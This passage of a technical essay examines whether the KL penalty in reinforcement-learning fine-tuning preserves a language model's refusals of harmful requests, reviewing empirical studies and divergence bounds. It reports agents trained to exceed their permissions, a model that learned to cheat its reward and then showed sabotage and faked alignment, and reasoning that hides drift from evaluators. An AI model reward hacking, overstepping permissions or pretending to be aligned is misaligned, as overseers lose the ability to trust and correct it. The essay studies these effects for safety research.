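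Hubinger and colleagues propose the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which could support the view that drift is a reasonable update. It holds that a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback is still a predictor, with its original distribution conditioned on something that earns high reward. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and think the KL penalty would help make it true if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. If the hypothesis is true and a model learns to answer every chemistry question, it may be reasonable to predict that it answers the dangerous ones too. The same reasoning could apply to a model that learns to cheat its checker.

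The first difficulty with this view is that the reward doesn't determine what the model is conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues note that training for helpfulness could condition the model on being a very helpful AI or on being an AI that pretends to be helpful. Either kind of AI would earn the reward equally well, but the two could answer a harmful request differently.

The strength of the evidence also depends partly on the developer's choice of beta. Halving beta squares the likelihood ratio between a correct and an incorrect answer, even though the model has solved the same problems. A developer who lowers beta to speed up learning therefore strengthens the evidence for the permissive assistant without observing anything new about it.

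Finally, gradient updates don't follow Bayes's rule across prompts. In the earlier model with two weights, adding a harmless chat prompt could either preserve refusals or reduce them to less than half a percent, depending on how the prompts shared the weights. The chat prompt had a flat reward, which is equally likely under every kind of assistant, so a Bayesian update would not have changed refusals at all. Coupling between gradients can thus produce drift that neither joint prior justifies.

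Even if the drift were a sound inference, it could be a bad result. A 52 percent refusal rate is a reasonable forecast for an unknown assistant, but a developer who wants 99 percent is choosing the assistant's behavior, and can make those refusals part of the target. The usual objective treats prompts separately, so under it, lost refusals on unseen harmful prompts are an approximation error. The shared-cause model is most useful for predicting which training tasks are likely to cause these losses.

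### A prior over answers is not a prior over weights

The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty does not cover unseen prompts the way a prior on the network's weights would. Bayesian statisticians can update such a prior on data and average the predictions of all plausible weights. The prior links prompts because the same weights answer all of them. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about data from uncertainty about the model in a footnote, and writes the Bayesian estimate as an average over the weights that pretraining leaves plausible.

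The KL penalty compares the model being trained with one frozen set of weights, and only by their probabilities on the training prompts. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities on those prompts therefore get the same penalty. This is why, in the model with two weights, the safe solution tied with the one that training found, where $\theta_2$ stayed at 0.

Adding a prior over weights would break this tie, but not necessarily in favor of safety. A bell-shaped prior centered on the reference's weights would make $\theta_2 = 0$ the most probable value, and the model would still refuse only 40 percent of the time. To protect refusals, the prior would have to give low probability to weights that make the model comply with harmful requests, so harmful prompts would have to enter the calculation in some form.

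### Amortized inference: one network for every prompt

Variational inference originally searched separately for each case's approximate posterior. Amortized inference instead trains one network that takes a case as input and outputs an approximate posterior, so the effort of training is spread over all cases. A language model trained with a KL penalty works the same way, since one set of weights produces the approximate posterior for every prompt.

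Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the error this shortcut adds. A variational autoencoder has two networks. The decoder generates an image from a short hidden code, and the encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given image. The encoder's total error, called the inference gap, has two parts. The approximation gap is the distance from the true posterior to the best distribution of the allowed type, such as a simple bell curve. The amortization gap is the additional error from using one network for all images. Cremer and colleagues measured it by optimizing a separate distribution for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's output. The table gives the gaps on training images, in nats, for the simplest type of distribution.

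| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| A simplified CIFAR-10, photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder images, most of the error came from sharing one network. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing. The definitions carry over to language models, but these numbers don't, because language models differ in size, task and training.

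For a language model, the amortization gap on a prompt is how much farther the policy is from the posterior because the same weights also handle other prompts. In the one-weight model, for example, training on a capability prompt and a chat prompt together left the policy 0.09 nats from the posterior on the capability prompt and 0.33 nats from it on the chat prompt. A tabular policy would have no gap on either.

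The bound limits the amortization gap only on the training prompts. A policy that reaches the maximum on every training prompt has no gap on any of them, but in practice the bound controls only the average gap across them. On an unseen harmful prompt, the gap can be zero or very large.

Experiments with autoencoders show that good inference on training cases may not carry over to new ones. Cremer and colleagues tracked the gaps on training and held-out images, and in every model the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) define a separate gap for this in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, which compares the trained encoder's error on new images with the error of the best distribution available for those images. When they trained a new encoder on the test images, the test score became almost stable, which suggests that most of the overfitting came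 from the original encoder.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a more flexible family of distributions can't close this gap by itself, because it improves the fit only on training images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) also argues that too much flexibility hurts generalization and that restricting the encoder can help. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder helps on training images, which is compatible with both claims. A bigger language model might therefore match its targets better on mathematics without staying any closer to the reference on harmful prompts.

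As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues widened the bound by training the encoder on both real images and images the decoder had generated, so that more inputs contributed to the objective. An equal mix of the two worked well.

The comparison with autoencoders is too favorable to the policy in one respect, because an autoencoder's test images resemble its training images, whereas a request for nerve-agent instructions looks little like an algebra problem. But it is also too harsh, because an encoder starts with random weights and must learn every posterior, while a policy starts as a copy of the reference. If prompts are independent, the policy therefore begins with the exact posterior on every harmful prompt that has a flat reward or lies outside training, and only training can introduce error there.

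### Sampling from the posterior without changing the weights

If the target doesn't depend on the method used to reach it, a developer can aim for the same posterior without training the policy. Rejection sampling and similar methods only select among the reference model's answers. They leave the weights unchanged, so any prompt not sent through the sampler gets exactly the reference model's answers, including its refusals.

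To test this, a researcher could train one copy of a model with a KL penalty and run a sampler on another, unchanged copy, using the same reference, reward and beta. If training reached its optimum, the two would give the same distribution of answers on the training prompts. Any difference in refusals on harmful prompts would then come from the changed weights. Someone who believes in a shared cause might object that the sampler has failed to learn something, but the comparison would still measure how much changing the weights contributes.

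Sampling has a cost every time the model answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, rejection sampling needs on average

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

draws per answer, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. That is 3.2 draws for a rate of 20 percent with beta at 0.5, but about 100 draws for a rate of 1 percent with a very small beta. Sampling also needs a score for the new answers. A mathematics checker works by comparing with a known result, and a user who already knew the result wouldn't need the model. Code is easier if the user has tests to run, but many tasks need a learned estimate of quality.

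Agentic Monte Carlo, by Hwang and colleagues, combines such an estimate with sequential Monte Carlo, which discards unpromising attempts before they finish. It applies to agents that take a series of actions.

1. The frozen model attempts training tasks, and a smaller model, the value function, learns to predict from a partial attempt how much reward will follow.
2. On a new task, the frozen model starts several attempts in parallel.
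3. At chosen steps, the method weights each attempt by the predicted reward and draws a new set with replacement, so that promising attempts multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. The surviving attempts continue to the end.

If the value function is exact, the distribution of the weighted attempts converges to the posterior as the number of attempts grows. Hwang and colleagues used a simplified estimate of the value function and 15 attempts, then kept the attempt with the highest reward. That suits the user, but it isn't a random draw from the posterior. Their results therefore measure how useful the approach is but not how accurately it samples the posterior.

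On SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, a single attempt by GPT-5.1 scored 0.09 on average. The best of 15 independent attempts scored 0.53, and Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.60 with 15 attempts, so most of the gain came from making more attempts. On TextCraft, a crafting game, Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.79, below the 0.89 from keeping the best of 15. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value function was trained on too little variety in GPT-5.1's attempts and discarded some good ones.

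They also compared the method with GRPO training. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciWorld, sampling beat published GRPO scores once it used 25 attempts. Training the value function took two to three hours on a workstation with two GPUs, whereas their own GRPO runs needed a machine with eight data-center GPUs. But GRPO does most of its computation once, during training, while the sampler has to make extra attempts on every task. At API prices, GPT-4.1-mini with Agentic Monte Carlo cost 14 cents on the shopping benchmark, 6 cents on SciWorld and 21 cents on TextCraft. The best of 15 attempts by GPT-5.1 cost two to three times as much.

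The benchmarks cover shopping, science experiments and crafting, so the scores give no evidence about refusals. Because the weights don't change, the model's refusals on other prompts don't change either, but a sampler can still cause harm on the prompts it handles. On the chemistry question about a toxic agent, which the reference refuses 99 percent of the time, a sampler that kept the best of 15 answers would comply about 14 percent of the time. The exact posterior would almost always comply, so the system is safer in this case because 15 samples are too few to approximate it.

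Hwang and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the results of all or part of the method. If the smaller network wrote the answers itself, its refusals would again depend on weights shared across prompts.

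## Changes in refusals and harmful answers after capability training

RLVR usually changes a model's answers to harmful requests much less than supervised fine-tuning does, according to two broad comparisons, one by Cho and colleagues and one by Elcock and colleagues. These comparisons don't show that the KL penalty keeps the changes small, because neither group trained an RLVR model without it, and the coefficients they used were tiny. Other models changed a great deal after reinforcement learning, especially when they were rewarded for bad behavior or had no safety training to begin with.

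### Six models before and after RLVR

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with the models they were fine-tuned from. Six had gone through RLVR, five on mathematics and one on programming. Three of these were published checkpoints, and Cho and colleagues trained the other three. The remaining two, OpenThinker and s1.1, had gone through supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning examples.

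Each model answered 1,418 prompts from five collections. The largest was BeaverTails, a broad set of harmful requests (1,000 prompts). The others contained requests for hate speech (178), prompts about physical dangers (100), prompts about controversial topics such as immigration (40), and an earlier set of harmful questions (100). A classifier from the HarmBench project labeled each answer as harmful or not, and a second model scored it from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful).

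On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. These averages weight every prompt equally. The results are more mixed when the same weighting is applied to each RLVR model's published scores separately. The last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

| Starting model | RLVR task | Harmful answers before | After | Change in points |
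|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, with GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, with REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |

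The whole reduction comes from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to about 60 percent of the prompts before any RLVR. The other four models gave harmful answers more often after training, by 2.4 points on average. Only the three Instruct models had substantial safety training to lose, and all three gave harmful answers more often. Weighting the five collections equally shrinks the rise for the two Instruct models trained on mathematics, to 1.3 points for the 7B model and 0.7 for the 32B model, and increases the programming model's rise to 1.0 point. Every sign in the table stays the same.

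The strongest evidence of a real change comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, whose rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent. That is nearly four standard errors, even if we treat the answers before and after training as unrelated samples. The second scorer's average harmfulness rating also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. The model's rate of harmful answers stayed at 6.7 percent on hate speech and fell slightly on physical dangers and controversial topics. The rises in the two 7B Instruct models are small enough to be chance.

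Cho and colleagues used a one-sided test, with no change after RLVR as the null hypothesis and an increase in harm as the only alternative. The p-value for the harmful-answer rate was 1.000, which they took as support for the claim that RLVR maintains safety. But a p-value near 1 in this test means that the average rate fell. The confidence interval for the average change ran from −4.1 to −2.3 points, so a two-sided test would have rejected the null hypothesis. Because the test pooled the models, the large drop in the two mathematics models also offset the rises in the others. For the 32B model on BeaverTails alone, the same one-sided test would have found an increase.

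The average also depends on which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Cho and colleagues name Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their list of models and in their comparison of algorithms, but their table of mathematics scores lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The published average of −3.2 follows only if the run started from the Math model. If it had started from the Instruct model, its harmful-answer rate would have risen by 25 points, and the average over the six models would have risen by about 4 points.

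The drop in harmful answers from the Math models may not mean they became safer. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model that becomes worse at answering requests outside mathematics can look safer. Cho and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Why the theorem does not explain these results

The invariance theorem of Cho and colleagues doesn't cover the five collections of harmful prompts, which were not in the objective. If it did, the 20-point drop in the REINFORCE++ run would contradict it as much as a 20-point rise would.

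Cho and colleagues count the similar results of two training algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE++, as support for the theory. But the results are similar only on the 0-to-4 harmfulness score, where GRPO gave 2.86 and REINFORCE++ gave 2.76 on BeaverTails. The share of harmful answers was 52.6 percent after GRPO and 38 percent after REINFORCE++. Both models came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the GRPO model was a published checkpoint with its own training recipe, so the algorithm wasn't the only difference between them.

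The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven, because the supervised models learned far more. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the 32B model scored 13.3 percent before training. The supervised models OpenThinker and s1.1 reached 60 and 53.3 percent, but the RLVR model reached only 16.7. On MATH500, an easier set, the RLVR model went from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, while both supervised models passed 91. A model that hardly changes at its task is less likely to change elsewhere. The two RLVR runs with large gains in mathematics went in opposite directions on safety. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.6 to 78.2 percent on MATH500 and became slightly more harmful, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO, rose from 63.6 to 80.2 percent and became less harmful.

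### Fifteen kinds of behavior in four models

Elcock and colleagues made a closer comparison using four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on competition mathematics and on programming, by RLVR and by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems. They then measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusal of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, refusal of such requests disguised by jailbreak templates, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and stated preferences for power or self-preservation.

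The study also used a test that can support a claim of no change. A score counts as equivalent to the starting model's only if the data rule out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. Scores that clearly moved count as shifted, and the rest are indeterminate. Each of the 60 results below covers one aspect in one model, averaged over the two tasks.

| | RLVR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
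| Average size of change, in points | 1.53 | 4.96 |
| Equivalent to the starting model | 47 | 32 |
| Indeterminate | 10 | 10 |
| Shifted | 3 | 18 |

All three shifts after RLVR occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, whose starting scores on those measures were unusual. It refused more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also answered more questions on a hallucination test, which changed its hallucination rate considerably. After supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores improved and 30 worsened, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18.4. Drift in this study therefore did not generally tend toward harm.

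This is better evidence than Cho and colleagues' averages that RLVR disturbs a chat model only slightly. But a 5-point equivalence margin is wide for behavior that should be rare. With enough test prompts, a model whose compliance with harmful requests doubled from 2 to 4 percent would still count as equivalent. Averaging the mathematics and programming runs can also cancel out changes in opposite directions.

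The two methods didn't move the weights by comparable amounts. On mathematics, supervised training took 351 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00002, and RLVR took 150 steps at a constant 0.000005. If the supervised schedule declined to zero, its learning rate summed over all steps was nearly five times RLVR's on mathematics and about twice RLVR's on programming. This sum roughly limits how far the weights can move, because the AdamW optimizer largely cancels differences in gradient size. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from these settings. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task once, so the spread between repeated runs is unknown.

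When Elcock and colleagues added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, it reduced drift mainly at the stronger settings. At the weakest setting, a beta of 0.05, the number of shifted scores barely changed, going from 32 to 33 out of 112. The RLVR runs used a beta of 0.005 and drifted least. The two coefficients aren't in the same units, but this ranking makes it harder to attribute RLVR's advantage to the penalty. Elcock and colleagues report that even the supervised runs with a beta of 0.5 preserved behavior less well than RLVR did.

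### How small beta is in practice

The KL coefficients in these studies are far below the values of 0.1 to 1 that are convenient for illustrating the closed formula for the optimum. Cho and colleagues most likely used 0.0001 and 0.001, judging from their training table, and they give no value for the checkpoints that others had trained. Elcock and colleagues used 0.005. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of forgetting, used 0.01.

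Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time and the policy learns to solve it every time. The policy's average reward rises by 0.5, and its KL divergence from the reference is at least 0.69 nats. With beta at 0.005, the penalty is about 0.0035, less than a hundredth of the gain. Even if the policy also changed its style enough to end up 20 nats from the reference, the penalty would be 0.1, only a fifth of the gain. The penalty can protect refusals on harmful prompts outside training only by limiting how far the policy moves on the training prompts, and a penalty this weak hardly limits that.

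GRPO weakens it further. The algorithm divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$, but doesn't divide the KL term in the loss. The update for a prompt is therefore proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] \;-\; \beta\sigma\,\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, and the coefficient in units of the original reward is $\beta\sigma$ instead of $\beta$. For rewards of 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5. If half the answers are correct, a beta of 0.005 acts like 0.0025. If one answer in 16 is correct, it acts like 0.0012.

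The usual code also changes the direction of the divergence. Shah and colleagues show that the KL estimate in GRPO's loss has the gradient of a token-by-token forward KL, from the reference to the policy. This matters for refusals because the forward KL penalizes new compliance less. In the earlier example of a policy that complies half the time, the penalty is 0.64 nats instead of 1.61. Elcock and colleagues used GRPO's KL estimate in their RLVR runs.

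Developers have a practical reason to keep beta low. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and smaller betas gave better accuracy where training was stable. With the estimator whose gradient is correct, raising beta from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 64.0 to 61.4 percent and on college biology questions from 64.7 to 51.7 percent.

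Other runs leave out the KL penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to 0 by default. So does *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), even though it aims to make a model safer. It combines a mathematics reward with a reward from a safety classifier, and relies on these rewards, without a reference model, to produce the intended behavior.

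### Training with the penalty on and off

To show that the penalty preserves refusals, researchers would have to run the same RLVR training with and without it and test both models on harmful prompts. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Elcock and colleagues did this. Several others have removed the penalty and measured outcomes other than refusals, which gives some idea of what it does at these strengths.

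In the most informative of these experiments, Lai and colleagues measured forgetting by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that processes both images and text on seven question-answering tasks in sequence, without returning to earlier ones. Accuracy on a task was on average 10.4 points below its peak after supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points below after GRPO. On ScienceQA, the first task, the supervised model fell from 95.2 to 76.1 percent, and the GRPO model from 95.6 to 93.0. As in the work of Elcock and colleagues, the learning rates differed, here by a factor of ten, which favored GRPO.

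Lai and colleagues then repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty. Average accuracy over the seven tasks was 59.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent with the penalty, so the penalty seems to contribute little to remembering earlier tasks. They conclude that reinforcement learning preserves knowledge for another reason, and offer an explanation that they present as consistent with their data but unproven. If all sampled answers to a question earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the question contributes no reward-driven update, whereas supervised training pushes the model toward the written answer regardless.

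Two details weaken the case for dropping the penalty. Training without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times, so the published scores come only from runs that converged. The penalty also seems to have mattered on general benchmarks outside the training sequence. One of them, POPE, tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in a picture. When asked to reason before answering, the original model scored 86.6 percent, the model trained by GRPO with the penalty scored 88.5, and the one trained without it scored 74.2. When the models answered directly, the one trained without the penalty did better, with 87.6 against 84.0.

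| Benchmark and type of prompt | Original model | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, with reasoning | 52.1 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| MMMU, direct answer | 48.7 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, direct answer | 40.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, direct answer | 82.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

On five of the six lines, the model trained without the penalty matched or beat the original, or fell short by at most 2.3 points. On the sixth, it lost 12.4 points in one way of using the model, a drop that a summary of task accuracy would have missed. If refusals behave like this score, the penalty could protect them in some settings without changing the headline numbers. But these benchmarks measure knowledge and perception, so neither result shows how refusals would have changed.

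*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a similar comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the KL term barely changed the model's final benchmark average and slightly slowed convergence. Its developers concluded that the penalty wasn't critical in their setup, though they kept it in the final run.

The KL penalty prevents collapse in runs that would otherwise fail. In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a small web-browsing agent completed 49.1 percent of its tasks before GRPO. Training without the penalty at a learning rate of 0.00002 reduced its completion rate to zero. With the penalty at a beta of 0.05 and the same learning rate, the agent again completed 49.1 percent, succeeding and failing in exactly the same episodes as before training. In that case, the penalty kept the old behavior by preventing any useful change. None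 of the other settings gave a reliable improvement either.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, the reward was the model's own certainty about its code. Without a KL penalty, accuracy peaked at 15.2 percent after about 50 steps and fell to 9.3 percent by step 200. A penalty with a beta of 0.005 only slowed the decline, and both versions ended with almost no variety in their answers. Shah and colleagues found a larger benefit in asynchronous training, where the model learns from answers written by slightly older versions of itself. Two of the four ways to include a penalty of 0.005 stabilized runs that were unstable without it.

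### Large changes after reinforcement learning

Unsafe behavior can increase sharply when the reward favors it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents can earn more reward by exceeding their permissions, although every task also has a permitted solution. Under restricted permission, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9 percent of attempts. After training on the task reward alone, that fell to 25.0 percent, even though the instructions stated the rules. A third model, trained from the same starting point but with lost reward for each broken rule, completed the task safely in 91.7 percent of attempts and did more useful authorized work than the starting model. The closed formula for the optimum predicts the drop in safety when the reward isn't flat, and changing the reward prevented it.

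Learning to cheat on a training task can also change behavior that the reward never covered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes an example from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). A model learned to cheat for reward in real coding environments and then became misaligned on six separate evaluations, which included sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

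That experiment fits the idea that a model's answers share a common cause, so that learning to cheat is evidence about the kind of assistant that is answering. It doesn't imply that training on algebra would have the same effect, because a checker that compares a number with 84 leaves little room for cheating. Elcock and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR changes little, but they cite the experiment as a reason not to regard reinforcement learning as inherently safe.

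Tool use is another exception. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that models trained to search refused plain harmful requests as often as before, but wrote far more harmful search queries when a short prompt made them search first.

Models without prior safety training show how much answers to harmful requests can change when nothing constrains them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including some from the RL-Zero series, which skips safety training. A judge model counted the unsafe final answers to prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse.

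| Training applied to the pretrained model | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| RL on precise instruction following | 10.3% |
| RL on a mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| RL on code | 25.7% |
| RL on mathematics | 35.1% |
| RL on general prompts | 55.7% |

Training on mathematics barely changed the rate of harmful answers, and raised it slightly on a second benchmark, AILuminate, from 35.4 to 39.2 percent. The other tasks changed the rate by 13 to 29 points, some raising it and others lowering it. General prompts may include some harmful requests, but instruction-following tasks are mostly about format and length, so the 29-point drop after training on them suggests that training on harmless prompts can strongly affect answers to harmful ones. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses, since an unhelpful answer to a harmful request also counts as safe.

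In the Olmo 3 models that did have safety training, the changes were smaller, and it wasn't clear that reinforcement learning caused them. The Instruct version gave unsafe answers to 3.0 percent of SORRY-Bench prompts after supervised training and 3.9 percent at the end. On AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8 to 9.8 percent. Between the two measurements, the model went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues found that the preference stage raised the unsafe rate and that reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Think version, which writes out long reasoning, ended at 7.6 percent on SORRY-Bench and 15.3 percent on AILuminate. Those rates are higher than the Instruct version's, but the two versions had different training data and objectives, so the gap can't be attributed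 to reasoning alone.

### Drift that a test can miss

Measured rates of refusals and harmful answers depend on how the test draws answers from the model. Elcock and colleagues tested refusals with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. In the earlier model with two prompts and one weight, refusals had fallen to 64 percent at $\theta = 8$, but greedy decoding would still have returned a refusal every time. A user who sampled several answers would have noticed the drop. Cho and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6, which also favors the most probable tokens, though less strictly.

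Whether the model reasons before it answers can matter just as much. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 47.1 to 52.8 percent in the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 percent in the largest. The differences were significant in the three smaller models when the comparison covered only prompts the model answered in both modes.

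In Kaplan's experiments, reasoning had the opposite effect and hid drift. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which does not, on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful examples. Llama's behavior worsened steadily as the share rose. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 percent of the examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced answers that began to worsen at lower shares and did so steadily, in line with changes in the model's internal activations. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift, and meaningless text in their place hid some of it.

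Kaplan's results show that a stable score in one mode can't rule out hidden drift. They are not evidence that RLVR models have such drift, because he used supervised fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data, which pushes a model much harder than algebra problems do. Tests that check only the final answer have a related problem. According to Kaplan, 40 to 80 percent of the misaligned responses in an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

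In their main tests, Cho and colleagues started all models' answers, including those of the safety-trained Instruct models, with a phrase prompting step-by-step thinking. When they removed this phrase for their 32B RLVR model as a check, its harmfulness scores changed.

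## KL divergence measured on prompts outside training

Researchers can measure the KL divergence on harmful prompts whether or not training included them. This can reveal drift that a refusal test misses, because KL depends on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. In the earlier model with two prompts and one weight, the KL on the harmful prompt had reached 0.99 nats while greedy decoding still produced a refusal. But KL can also rise when only the wording or length of the answers changes, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the model refuses less.

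### Estimating the divergence

Kini and colleagues use the same estimate as training code, but on test prompts that they choose. They average the log ratios of answers sampled from the trained model:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i).$$

If the trained model writes a particular refusal with probability 0.2 and the reference with probability 0.05, that answer contributes log 4, or 1.39 nats. An answer that has become less likely contributes a negative number.

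Shenfeld and colleagues compute the KL divergence in the opposite direction, sampling from the original model and averaging the log ratio of the original probability to the new one. Answers that only the trained model would give never appear in these samples, so new compliance with harmful requests raises the divergence only by lowering the probability of the sampled refusals.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) defines drift as the expected divergence from the distribution of human language, over prompts that people write. Nobody can compute an answer's exact probability under that distribution. A developer who wants to know whether refusals survived can use the frozen safety-trained model as the reference instead.

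### Totals and per-token averages

The log ratio of an answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the total grows with length. If each token contributes 0.1 nats on average, a 10-token refusal totals 1 nat and a 500-token explanation totals 50 nats. Comparing prompts or models whose answers differ in length therefore requires a per-token average.

Reasoning models make the problem worse because they write a reasoning trace $z$ before the final answer $y$. As Kini and colleagues point out, the divergence over both together splits into two parts:

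$$\mathrm{KL}(z, y) = \mathrm{KL}(z) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y \mid z)\big].$$

The first part can be very large even if the trained model answers exactly as the reference would after the same trace. A user who sees only the final answers may notice a much smaller change.

Averaging KL divergence per token can hide an important change. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 1 percent of the time, and the trained model always complies but words its answers as the reference does when it complies. The KL divergence over the whole answer is 4.6 nats, but for a 300-token answer the average is 0.015 nats per token, which looks negligible. A per-token average also isn't a divergence between distributions over whole answers. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to select fine-tuning data, notes that the formula for whole sequences sums the token terms without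 dividing by length and has to account for where each sequence ends.

Measuring the divergence at each position separately preserves more information. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) does this for models before and after RLVR on competition mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric, bounded relative of KL. The paper selects positions where the divergence exceeds 0.1 and checks how highly the original model ranked the tokens that the trained model prefers. On harmful prompts, the same analysis could show whether training changed the opening words, which usually determine whether the model refuses, or only the style of what follows.

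### Converting nats into refusal rates

The data-processing inequality says that merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. If we sort all answers to a harmful prompt into refusals and compliant answers, the divergence between the two refusal rates is therefore a lower limit on the full divergence. With $a$ for the trained model's refusal rate and $b$ for the reference's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

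The table gives this lower limit in nats for several outcomes. The last column puts the reference first in the KL divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues do.

| Refusal rate after training | Reference refuses 99% | Reference refuses 99.99% | Reference refuses 99%, reference first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 3.91 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3.82 | 7.96 | 2.22 |
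| 0% | 4.61 | 9.21 | infinite |

A fall in refusals from 99 to 50 percent thus needs at least 1.6 nats on that prompt. Conversely, a small divergence guarantees that refusals survive. If the KL is 0.1 nats and the reference refuses 99 percent of the time, the trained model must still refuse at least about 92 percent of the time. The same limit applies to the average refusal rate over a set of prompts if the KL is averaged over the same set.

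*TMS* (2026), which proposes a form of supervised fine-tuning, proves a more general limit. For any score between 0 and 1, the average score changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At 0.1 nats that allows a change of 45 percentage points. The limit can be halved, since $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ is also valid for such scores, but even 22 points is much looser than the limit from the refusal formula, which uses the reference's refusal rate. Above 2 nats, neither version rules out any change. The theorem also requires measuring the divergence and the score on the same prompts, so a small KL on mathematics problems doesn't limit how many refusals are lost on other prompts.

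A large divergence doesn't imply that refusals have fallen. The total splits into a part for the decision and a part for the wording:

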